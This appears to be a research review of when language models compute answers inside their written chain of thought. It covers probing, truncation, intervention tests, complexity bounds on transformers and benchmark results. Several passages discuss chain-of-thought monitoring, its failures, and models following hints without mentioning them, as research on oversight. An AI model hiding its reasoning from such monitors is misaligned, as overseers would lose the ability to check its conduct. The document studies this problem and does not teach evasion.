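# Which tasks make language models compute their answers in visible reasoning

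## What it means to compute an answer in written reasoning, and how it is tested

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It can answer a question immediately or write out its reasoning first. The text it writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. The practice started as a prompting technique. Adding a line such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt raised accuracy on arithmetic and logic problems. Newer systems, called reasoning models, write long chains of thought by default because their developers train them to reason at length and reward correct final answers.

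On some tasks, a language model works out its answer in its chain of thought. On others, it has already formed the answer by the time it writes the first word of reasoning, and the text leads up to that answer without helping to produce it.

The difference matters for safety because developers read chains of thought to check what a model is doing, usually by having a second model read them. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), readers given the chain of thought were far better at spotting misbehaviour and other properties of interest than readers given only actions and final outputs. But a reader can catch only what appears in the text. The difference also matters for efficiency, since every token takes time and computing power. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the small open model Qwen3-4B writes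 an average of 760 more tokens after its answer last changes. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 2%. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to cut the number of tokens large reasoning models wrote by up to 80% on exam questions that mostly call for recall, but by only 30% on graduate-level science questions.

### What writing adds to a transformer

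Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token in the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can add information from earlier positions to the vector at a given position, and then transforms that vector. The vectors inside the network are called its activations. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one and adds it to the text, which completes one forward pass. The next token takes another pass, with the longer text as input.

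A language model uses the same number of layers in each pass, whether the question is easy or hard. A single pass can do many computations in parallel, but sequential steps must fit within those layers because each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. Writing allows longer sequential computations. Each token the model writes enters the first layer of the next pass, so a result from a late layer, once written, is available to every layer of that pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the written text to working memory and point out that information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through this text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, formalized the argument by bounding the longest computation that fits between one readable token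 and the next.

The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's reasoning with rows of dots, and the extra forward passes did not improve its accuracy.

Answering a recall question such as "What is the capital of France?" takes one lookup, because the network stored the link between France and Paris in training. The model could write two sentences about France first, but its answer would not depend on them.

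Now take a small chain of equations, of a type that Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave to nine models:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2. What is A?

Only C can be calculated directly. It is 3, which makes B equal to 5 and A equal to 6. The second and third additions each need the result of the one before, so the task has a serial depth of three, meaning three steps that must happen in order. The order of the equations makes the task harder, because a transformer can use only earlier text at each point, and it reads "A = 1 + B" before it has seen what B is. A model that has to answer immediately must do all three additions within its layers, whereas a model that writes out its working can do them one at a time. Once it has written "C = 3", for example, it needs only 2 + 3 to find B.

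A deep network may well be able to do three steps without writing them down. Counting steps gives a reason to expect that writing will help, but only experiments can show how many steps a given model can do silently. Results are mixed even for questions with two steps. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a report on research at the AI company Anthropic, says that when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it identified Texas internally before answering Austin, with nothing written in between. Yet *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) notes that models often fail such questions without a chain of thought even when they can answer each half separately.

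### Necessity, precomputation and causal reliance

The statement that a model "reasons in its chain of thought" combines three separate questions. The first, necessity, is whether the model could have answered correctly without writing. The second, precomputation, is whether the model, on an occasion when it does write, has already formed its final answer before it starts. The third, causal reliance, is whether the text determines the final answer, so that different text would have led to a different answer.

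The term post-hoc reasoning belongs with the last two. Lanham and colleagues define it as reasoning that the model produces after the conclusion is already guaranteed, and they warn that appearing before the answer on the page does not make the reasoning its cause. In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term for steps that rationalise a predetermined answer and do not reflect how the model really decided. The timing alone does not justify that last condition, because a model could settle on an answer and then correctly describe how it got there, as Lanham and colleagues allow. The narrower sense, reasoning that is written after the answer is settled and therefore does not determine it, is the one that experiments can test.

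Even if a model has computed an answer before it starts writing, its reasoning is not necessarily post-hoc, because the model may still change that answer. Kyle Cox's blog post *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* includes a causal diagram of the possibilities. The early answer can affect the final answer either through the written reasoning or directly, or in both ways.

Real cases show how far the three questions come apart. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models whether sentences about historical events contained anachronisms. The models' answers were almost perfectly readable from their activations before any reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers. By these measures the text looks idle. But when the experimenters swapped in reasoning that argued for the opposite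 answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time. So a model can hold an answer, have no need of the text, and still give way to it, which means that the text can act as a check on an answer already formed. (The misleading text came from the experimenters. How often a model's own writing overturns its first answer is a separate matter.)

A model may also compute its answer in the written steps when it could have answered without them. On a shorter chain with two additions, Kudo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of answers right with no written steps. When the prompt called for written steps, the answer was readable before the writing began only 17.9% of the time. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so, and *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) provides evidence of propensity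 from eleven models. The experimenters gave the models hints that needed decoding, and the models tended to decode them in writing even when they could have done so silently. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 0.30 for any pairing of model and hint type. The same experiments show that necessity depends on both the model and the task, since a task that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force another to.

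A model's early answer may also be a poor guess. Datta and colleagues made Qwen3-4B give an answer before it began reasoning and again after every sentence of its reasoning. On 32% of questions, the answer changed at least once. The model gave an initial answer on those questions too, because the prompt required one, but that guess could still change. An early answer counts as precomputed only if it is also the final answer.

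Clear answers to all three questions still don't establish whether a reader can learn what they want from the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer, but an automated reader still missed the property it was looking for. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for security vulnerabilities in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. They found relevant information inside the models that influenced the output, but a reader of the text, even when given the reference answer, did no better than always guessing the most common verdict.

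### Four kinds of test

As Shen and colleagues stress, no one can directly compare a model's real reasoning with what it writes, so the evidence is always indirect. Direct answering gives evidence about whether the model needs the written reasoning. Early answering and probing mainly give evidence about whether it computed the answer before writing the reasoning, and intervention gives evidence about whether the answer causally depends on what was written.

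Direct answering is the simplest test. The experimenter instructs the model to give only the answer, often after a few worked examples with the reasoning removed, and compares its accuracy with its accuracy when it writes out its reasoning. Both figures should be compared with chance, the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options and 50% on an evenly split yes-or-no task. If accuracy is high with written reasoning and at chance without it, the model needs to write out its reasoning on that task. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) gives a clear example, using problems in which every intermediate state has one correct value. Without written reasoning, every capable model was at chance, with a mean accuracy of 0.041.

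If a model is equally accurate with and without written reasoning, it does not need the reasoning to do as well on average. It may still have computed its answers in the reasoning, even if it could have answered at once, so equal accuracy does not show that the reasoning was post-hoc, as researchers often assume. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also reported results that complicate this assumption. Answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning came mostly from questions on which the model held a strong belief beforehand, but reasoning that misrepresented the model's decision was more likely where the belief was weak.

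A low score without reasoning can also mean that the model failed to give a usable answer, not that it was unable to work out the correct one. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the model Kimi-K2.5 scored 79% with reasoning at judging whether a text was positive or negative, and 3% when told to reply with just one of the two words. Stricter wording of the instruction did not help, and the paper concludes that the model cannot do the task without reasoning. But random guessing would score about 50% on an evenly split set, so a score of 3% suggests that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer.

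Early answering, also called truncation or forced answering, looks inside a chain of thought that already exists. Lanham and colleagues let the model write its full reasoning, cut the text after each sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what remained. Datta and colleagues do the same with reasoning models by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning. The result is a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning and Aₙ after all of it. The last change of answer happens at

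t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ },

and the settling point comes directly after it. Suppose the series on a multiple-choice question runs C, C, B, C, D, D, D. The last change is from A₃ to A₄, so the answer settles on D after the fourth sentence. The single B is probably noise. Brief flips of this kind are common, about three per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions, and for part of their analysis Datta and colleagues therefore count a change only if the new answer lasts for several sentences.

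When the forced answers match the final one from the start, the later text did not change the outcome, as we would expect from post-hoc reasoning. A match can also occur without post-hoc reasoning. With four options, a blind guess agrees with the final answer a quarter of the time. The prompt used to force an answer also gives the model a few more forward passes, as Boppana and colleagues note, so the model may work out the answer only then. When the forced answer differs from the final one, the model had most likely not yet settled on an answer, though cutting off the reasoning abruptly can also cause a wrong answer from a model that was on its way to the right one.

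In probing, the experimenter examines the model's activations instead of asking it for an answer. The experimenter runs the model on many questions, saves the activations at a chosen position, such as the last token before the reasoning, and records the model's eventual answers. A simple classifier, called a probe, is trained to predict those answers from the activations and then tested on new questions. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activation values at one position. Cox and colleagues built theirs by taking the average activation on questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracting the average for "no". The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activation points in that direction.

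The usual score for such a two-way probe is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model later answers "yes" than to a random one it answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0, whatever the share of "yes" answers. With more than two possible answers, researchers generally report plain accuracy, for which the chance level is less obvious. The values in Kudo and colleagues' equations are single digits, which suggests a chance level of 10%, but a probe that always names the most common digit can score higher. On the chain with two additions, the probes for five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% on the final answer before the models began writing, as would happen if the probes had learned only to name the most common digit.

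A high score before the reasoning starts shows that the answer is decodable, meaning that the activations carry enough information to predict it. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, and a probe that scores well in the middle of the reasoning may only be detecting the next word. A low score shows only that this probe couldn't decode the answer at this position. Boppana and colleagues got near-chance results from ordinary linear probes on long chains of thought, then succeeded on the same models with an attention probe, which weighs and pools the activations of many positions. A low score can also come from probing too early. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer the two-addition problem directly, a probe could read the answer with only 40.8% accuracy before the output began, but the model got 77.8% right, so much of the computation evidently happened in the last few passes.

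In an intervention test, researchers change something, such as the text of the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes with it. Lanham and colleagues put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, then let the model continue from there until it answered, a method called free continuation. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* replaces one step with a wrong but possible value and counts how often the rest of the reasoning and the answer agree with that value. If the answer follows the change, the text can determine the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it.

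Corruption tests can detect where an answer is written down rather than where it is computed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows this with school mathematics problems whose worked solutions end in a line stating the answer. Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted only the statement of the answer and left the working intact, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points, so the first test had mostly detected where the answer was written. Garcia also calls for a control in which the model sees only the question. If the model does equally well without the solution, its accuracy under corruption doesn't show which steps matter.

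Experimenters can also change the activations. In steering, they add a probe's direction to the activations while the model writes, to see whether the answer flips. Cox and colleagues found that this flipped more answers than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. However, they steered at every position, including those where the model states its answer, so part of the effect may come from nudging the final word rather than changing an earlier decision. Activation patching copies activations from a run on a different problem into the current one. Kudo and colleagues did this on the two-addition chain while holding the written text fixed. Patching activations at the written steps often switched the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching them at the question had little effect. This is good evidence that the answer depended on the written part, though, as they note,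 activations carry many kinds of information at once and a patch moves all of it.

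## Serial depth and the gain from written reasoning on five benchmarks

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a stricter argument for written reasoning than counting steps does. Researchers model one forward pass as a circuit of limited depth and try to determine which problems no such circuit can solve, whatever its weights.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

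A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns input bits into output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another.

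TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits built from these four gates can solve at constant depth, meaning that the depth stays the same however long the input gets. The circuit can grow wider, but the number of gates may grow only polynomially in the input length n, like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ. The smaller class AC⁰ has the same definition without majority gates.

TC⁰ includes some problems that seem to need many serial steps. A person adding a thousand digits modulo 7 from left to right needs 999 steps, but the order of the digits doesn't affect the result, so a circuit with majority gates can count the ones, the twos and so on all at once and then combine the totals. Multiplying two long numbers is also in TC⁰. AC⁰ circuits cannot count in this way, and the standard example of a problem they cannot solve is parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones).

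Suppose a thousand instructions each rearrange five cups, and the question is where one cup ends up. Counting how often each instruction occurs is not enough to answer it, because the order matters. A circuit can still save time by merging neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand instructions. The depth then grows with the logarithm of the input length rather than staying constant. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with at most two inputs per gate, and the cup problem is one of the hardest in it. If TC⁰ contained the cup problem, it would contain all of NC¹.

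Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ does not contain every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that no one has proved this. Most statements about what transformers cannot do in one pass therefore depend on a conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the numbers inside the network have just enough bits to record a position in the text. A circuit of constant depth can then imitate each layer, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits still gives constant depth. If the usual conjectures hold, no such transformer can solve systems of linear equations of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers processing all positions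 in parallel, which also makes them quick to train. They note that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, which matters for benchmarks because a transformer may easily solve short instances of the same problem.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that some transformer with d layers can decide whether a path connects two points in any graph of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. That is 16 points for 28 layers and about four million for 64 layers. This proves that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible rearrangements. A model with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements in a row in one pass, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the layers made the number nearly four times as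 large, so a model's layer count is a poor estimate of how many steps it can do without writing them out.

### What written tokens add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer with an idealized form of attention gains from writing a given number of tokens before it answers. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small at best. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads, and so can solve the cup problem. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

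*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain by constructing a transformer that evaluates a circuit one gate per token. At each step, the transformer looks up the values of the gate's inputs in the text so far, computes the gate's output and writes it down. Writing the value down resets its depth to zero, so T written tokens are enough for any circuit of T gates. The paper also shows why very short chains add nothing. A chain of k binary tokens has only 2ᵏ possible contents, so if k is about log n, a shallow circuit can try all of them in parallel and keep the one that is consistent.

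Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. To rule out that written steps help only by providing more training data, they gave some models the intermediate results as training labels but did not let them write those results down and read them back. On rearrangements of five items, these models mostly stayed near the chance level of 20%, while models that wrote out the steps learned the task. On sums modulo 7, which a circuit can compute in parallel, shallow models trained with intermediate results as labels did well at moderate lengths without writing out the steps.

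These theorems are about solving every instance of a problem, so a model might still solve almost all of them without writing. He and his colleagues address this by looking at average accuracy. If the usual conjecture holds, a single pass can do no better than guessing on their 60-way problem when the inputs are long enough. With written steps, their small models reached 100% accuracy on inputs of up to 128 rearrangements. With filler in place of the steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing.

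### A proof without conjectures, and the prompts it covers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a limit that needs no conjecture. Their task is to apply L functions in sequence. The prompt lists each function as a table of inputs and outputs, together with a query w. The model has to compute

i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1}).

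In the hard version, the tables come in reverse order and the query comes last. The network therefore processes the table for f_L before it has any information about which entry it will need, just as it processes "A = 1 + B" before the value of B. Later positions can attend to the table, but each layer can pass on only a limited number of bits.

The theorem states that a transformer with L layers cannot solve the task whenever

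H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt in tokens. H is the number of attention heads in a layer, the units that fetch information from other positions. Each head handles vectors of d numbers with p bits each, so the left side measures how much information a layer can bring to one position. One extra layer makes the task easy for a small model. So does writing: a single layer is enough if the model can write out the L steps. An earlier result, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), covered only models with one layer.

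The exponent 2^(−4L) shrinks so fast as layers are added that the theorem doesn't apply to real models on benchmark prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer, with vectors of 128 numbers at 16 bits each, which gives H·d·p = 57,344. For one layer of that width, the exponent is 1/16, so the prompt length n would have to be at least 57,344¹⁶, or about 10⁷⁶ tokens. For the model's full 28 layers, Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that the bound would begin to apply at about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. Benchmark prompts have a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

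The number of steps doesn't match either. The theorem rules out composing 28 functions with 28 layers, but the same paper shows that 28 layers are enough for 27. A school word problem takes two to eight steps. If a 28-layer model fails at four steps without writing, this theorem is not the reason, and the cause is more likely to lie in what the model learned. Kurtulush accepts this and treats the bound as motivation for an experiment, not as a source of predictions. (The study's preregistration had presented its hypotheses as predictions of the bound.)

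### Direct answers and written reasoning in three models

Kurtulush tested three open models from 2024 on five benchmarks. The models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-32B, answer without a built-in reasoning phase. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder mathematics problems. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and ARC-Challenge contains multiple-choice science questions. HumanEval contains tasks that require writing short Python functions. Each model answered the first 800 questions of each test, or all 164 for HumanEval, once directly and once with a chain of thought.

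The program cut off direct answers after 32 tokens on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The limit was 64 tokens on MATH, where the answer needs special formatting, and 256 on HumanEval, where the answer is a whole function. With a chain of thought, the limit was 2,048 tokens. The limits of 32 and 64 tokens allow more than one forward pass but leave little room for written reasoning.

The table gives accuracy in percent for direct answers, then for answers with a chain of thought, with the gain in brackets.

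| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |

Written reasoning raised scores by 54 to 68 points on mathematics and by at most 4.6 on the two multiple-choice tests. On HumanEval, it raised or lowered scores depending on the model. Kurtulush had also predicted that a chain of thought would lower scores on MMLU, but it did not. An early draft reported a drop because of a scoring error. The scoring program took the first capital letter in the output as the answer, so it recorded "A" whenever a model went through the options one by one.

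Written reasoning can change which questions a model gets right without changing its average score. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen-2.5-7B got 39 questions right only with a chain of thought and another 39 right only without one, so the net gain was zero. Together, these questions make up nearly a tenth of the test.

Kurtulush gave each benchmark a serial depth score and found a rank correlation of 0.66 between that score and the gain from written reasoning across all 15 pairings of model and benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the depth score takes only two values: 4 for GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, and 1 for MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The correlation therefore only compares two groups of benchmarks, which also differ in subject and answer format. With groups of these sizes, it could not have exceeded 0.85, and it fell short of that only because of one model's result on HumanEval.

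The comparison within each benchmark is more informative, since the format stays the same while the number of steps varies. Kurtulush counted the calculator steps in the reference solutions for GSM8K and used the number of equations as a rough measure for MATH. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, in percent correct:

| Steps in the problem | 1 | 2–3 | 4–6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, direct | 54.2 | 53.8 | 18.0 | 7.1 |
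| GSM8K, chain of thought | 97.9 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| MATH, direct | 45.5 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| MATH, chain of thought | 88.3 | 88.4 | 85.1 | 82.7 |

Direct accuracy falls steeply as the number of steps increases, while accuracy with written reasoning barely changes. If problems with more steps were harder in every way, both should fall. The last GSM8K column covers only 14 problems, so its 7.1% is a single correct answer, but the drop from 53.8% to 18.0% is based on several hundred problems.

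The first column fits the explanation less well. A problem with one calculator step should fit easily into 64 layers, yet the model missed almost half of these when it answered directly and almost none when it wrote out its reasoning. Perhaps the count leaves out other work that takes several steps, such as turning the story into a calculation or carrying digits. Or the model may have learned to solve such problems mainly in writing. The number of calculator steps explains how fast direct accuracy falls, but not why it is already low on one-step problems.

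Kurtulush also notes that a chain of thought gives a model both a place to store intermediate results and much more computation, and that the experiment cannot separate the two. He and colleagues provide a partial control on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. They let four reasoning models finish their chains, then replaced the text with filler before the models answered. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 60 points, about as much as Kurtulush's models lost on MATH by answering directly. Filler gives a model more text to process in parallel but no further sequential steps, and this extra computation did not make up for the missing content. The four models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems without it.

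### Task labels and memorised answers

The theoretical labels are the weakest part of Kurtulush's study. Kurtulush labelled each benchmark as an abstract problem from complexity theory: composing functions for GSM8K and MATH, comparing two sets for MMLU, and a form of parity for ARC-Challenge. As a check, a separate language model, Gemma-2-27B, labelled 964 individual questions. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.293, against a target of 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels matched on 96% of GSM8K questions but only 1.5% of ARC-Challenge questions. Gemma put most of the ARC-Challenge questions in the same category as MMLU, as matching facts to options.

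Kurtulush replies that the predictions depend only on whether a task is deep or shallow. This reply works for ARC-Challenge, where both labels are shallow. It works less well for HumanEval, whose depth score of 4 was chosen based on Gemma's labels.

Another problem with Kurtulush's term for the two mathematics benchmarks, "P-complete", is that it describes how a problem behaves as its instances grow without limit. A problem is P-complete if it is among the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so that a fast parallel method for it would give one for all the others. GSM8K problems stop at about eight steps, and a constant-depth circuit can handle any task with a fixed maximum size, if only by storing every answer. Even without a maximum, arithmetic of this kind seems to belong to a lower complexity class. To argue that transformers cannot evaluate long arithmetic expressions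 in one pass, *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) compares the task with a problem that is complete for NC¹, the class of the cup problem. The gains on GSM8K and MATH are real, but they don't test a theorem about P-complete problems.

A high direct score does not necessarily mean that a task is shallow, since the model may have seen the questions in training. Kurtulush considers it almost certain that MMLU and ARC-Challenge were in the training data of all three models. Recalling a memorised answer takes one lookup, however many steps the question would otherwise need. The model then has the answer before it writes anything, but this reflects its training data rather than the task.

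Memorised solutions could inflate the mathematics scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that Qwen2.5 models are susceptible to contamination on MATH-500, and two of Kurtulush's three models belong to that family. Kurtulush therefore repeated the GSM8K test with GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the problems' structure but changes the names and numbers. The gains from written reasoning were 65.4, 65.4 and 59.8 points, close to the original 68.0, 59.9 and 53.9. The largest model's direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so it may have recalled some answers, but memorisation does not explain the gain. Kurtulush did not run a similar check for MATH or the multiple-choice tests.

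### The same pattern across 110 papers

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a much broader survey, *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, in line with Kurtulush's results, but there was little or none on commonsense questions and reading comprehension.

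MMLU mixes both kinds of question, and Sprague and colleagues separated them by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU. On the rest, the two ways of answering were almost equally accurate. So the small gains in Kurtulush's MMLU results may well average large gains on a few calculations with almost no gain on many questions of fact. But because the equals sign can come from the model's response, the test partly picks out the questions that the model answered by calculating.

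Another of their experiments tested which part of the work benefits from writing. Models first turned mathematics and logic problems into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. They then stated the result at once or worked through the plan in writing, or an external program executed it. For many models and datasets, having the plan did not account for most of the gain. Working through the steps in writing helped more, especially on mathematics, and the external program usually did better still. This supports the idea that written text helps by holding intermediate results, since the model had already worked out what to calculate.

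A task can have several steps and still gain little or nothing from written reasoning. MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, showed no overall gain. StrategyQA, whose questions also break down into steps, showed a small but consistent gain in 10 of the 14 models. Sprague and colleagues attribute this to how easy the individual steps are.

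## Chained arithmetic

Benchmark scores show how much a model gains from writing out its reasoning, but not when it computes each number. Chains of small equations make this timing easier to study because every intermediate value has one correct digit and its own place in the text. Kudo and colleagues used such chains to follow each value from the problem statement to the final answer.

The problems come in five levels. Each level has 12,000 problems, generated by varying the letters and numbers. Probes were trained on 10,000 of them and tested on the other 2,000. The prompt for each problem included three solved examples from the same level, with every step written out. With these examples, eight of the nine models solved at least 98% of the problems at every level they attempted. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, solved only 38% at Level 5.

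Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and letter. Each probe predicts which of the ten digits the letter stands for. They count a value as readable from the first position where the probe at the best layer is right more than 90% of the time:

t₉₀(v) = min { t : max_ℓ acc(t, ℓ, v) > 0.9 }

Here acc(t, ℓ, v) is the test accuracy of the probe for letter v at position t and layer ℓ. Position 0 is the first token of the written reasoning, so a negative t₉₀ means the value was readable while the model was still processing the problem.

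### When each value becomes readable

A Level 3 problem looks like this:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. What is A?

After the worked examples, the model writes six equations: A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. Before Qwen2.5-7B starts writing, the best probe for A is right 17.9% of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common digit, and the best probe for B is right 50.5% of the time. Probe accuracy for B does not exceed 90% until the third equation, B = 5, and accuracy for A does not exceed 90% until the sixth, A = 6. Both then reach 100%.

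A probe next to a written digit may simply read that digit, so the scores from before the model starts writing are more informative. The table shows these scores in percent for Qwen2.5-7B at all five levels, sorted by how many additions each value needs.

| Level | Example | No addition | One addition | Two additions | Three additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2. A? | B: 100 | A: 35.8 | | |
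| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A. B? | | A: 49.2 | B: 21.2 | |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3. A? | | B: 50.5 | A: 17.9 | |
| 4 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5. A? | | B: 47.7, C: 43.7 | A: 17.2 | |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2. A? | | C: 50.6 | B: 22.6 | A: 18.1 |

Values stated in the problem are fully readable. The score falls to between 36% and 51% for values that require one addition, and to nearly chance for values that require two. Each value that the model had to calculate and later wrote down scored above 90% only in the equation that stated it.

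The order of the equations makes little difference. In Level 2, "A = 2 + 3" comes before "B = 1 + A", so the model could add as it processes the equations, but the final answer is readable only 21.2% of the time, compared with 17.9% when the order is reversed.

Level 4 includes an equation that is irrelevant to the answer. The probe decodes its value, C, almost as well as it decodes B, which the model needs. This suggests that the model handles every sum it reads in the same way, whether or not the question requires it.

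The other models show the same pattern at Level 3. These are the best scores before the reasoning begins, in percent:

| Model | Sub-answer B | Final answer A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.1 | 18.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 36.9 | 17.8 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 37.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.2 | 17.8 |
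| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 28.9 | 17.8 |

In all nine models, B becomes readable in the third written equation and A in the sixth. Model family affects the sub-answer score more than size does. Qwen2.5-7B scores higher than Yi-1.5-34B, which is nearly five times as large. Within the Qwen family, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raises the score for B by 17 points and does not change the score for A.

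### What a half-readable sum means

A score of 50% for B could mean that the model has added 2 and 3 on about half of the problems, or that the probe did the adding. Suppose the activations at some position hold the addends x and y separately. A linear probe can give each digit s the score s(x + y) − s²/2. This score is a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant, and it is highest at s = x + y. For 2 and 3, the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the probe outputs 5 even though the model has not added the numbers.

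In an earlier version of the paper, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, the probes read B with 99.7% accuracy and A with 54.7% before Qwen2.5-7B began writing. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models solve the simple parts in advance and leave only longer calculations to the chain. In the current version, the same two figures are 50.5% and 17.9%, and the conclusion is that models compute their answers while writing. Both versions use the same model and type of problem, so the results must depend heavily on something else in the set-up, such as the data, the prompts or the training of the probes. The two versions disagree about values that need one addition, but in both, the probes can't reliably read values that need two before the model starts writing.

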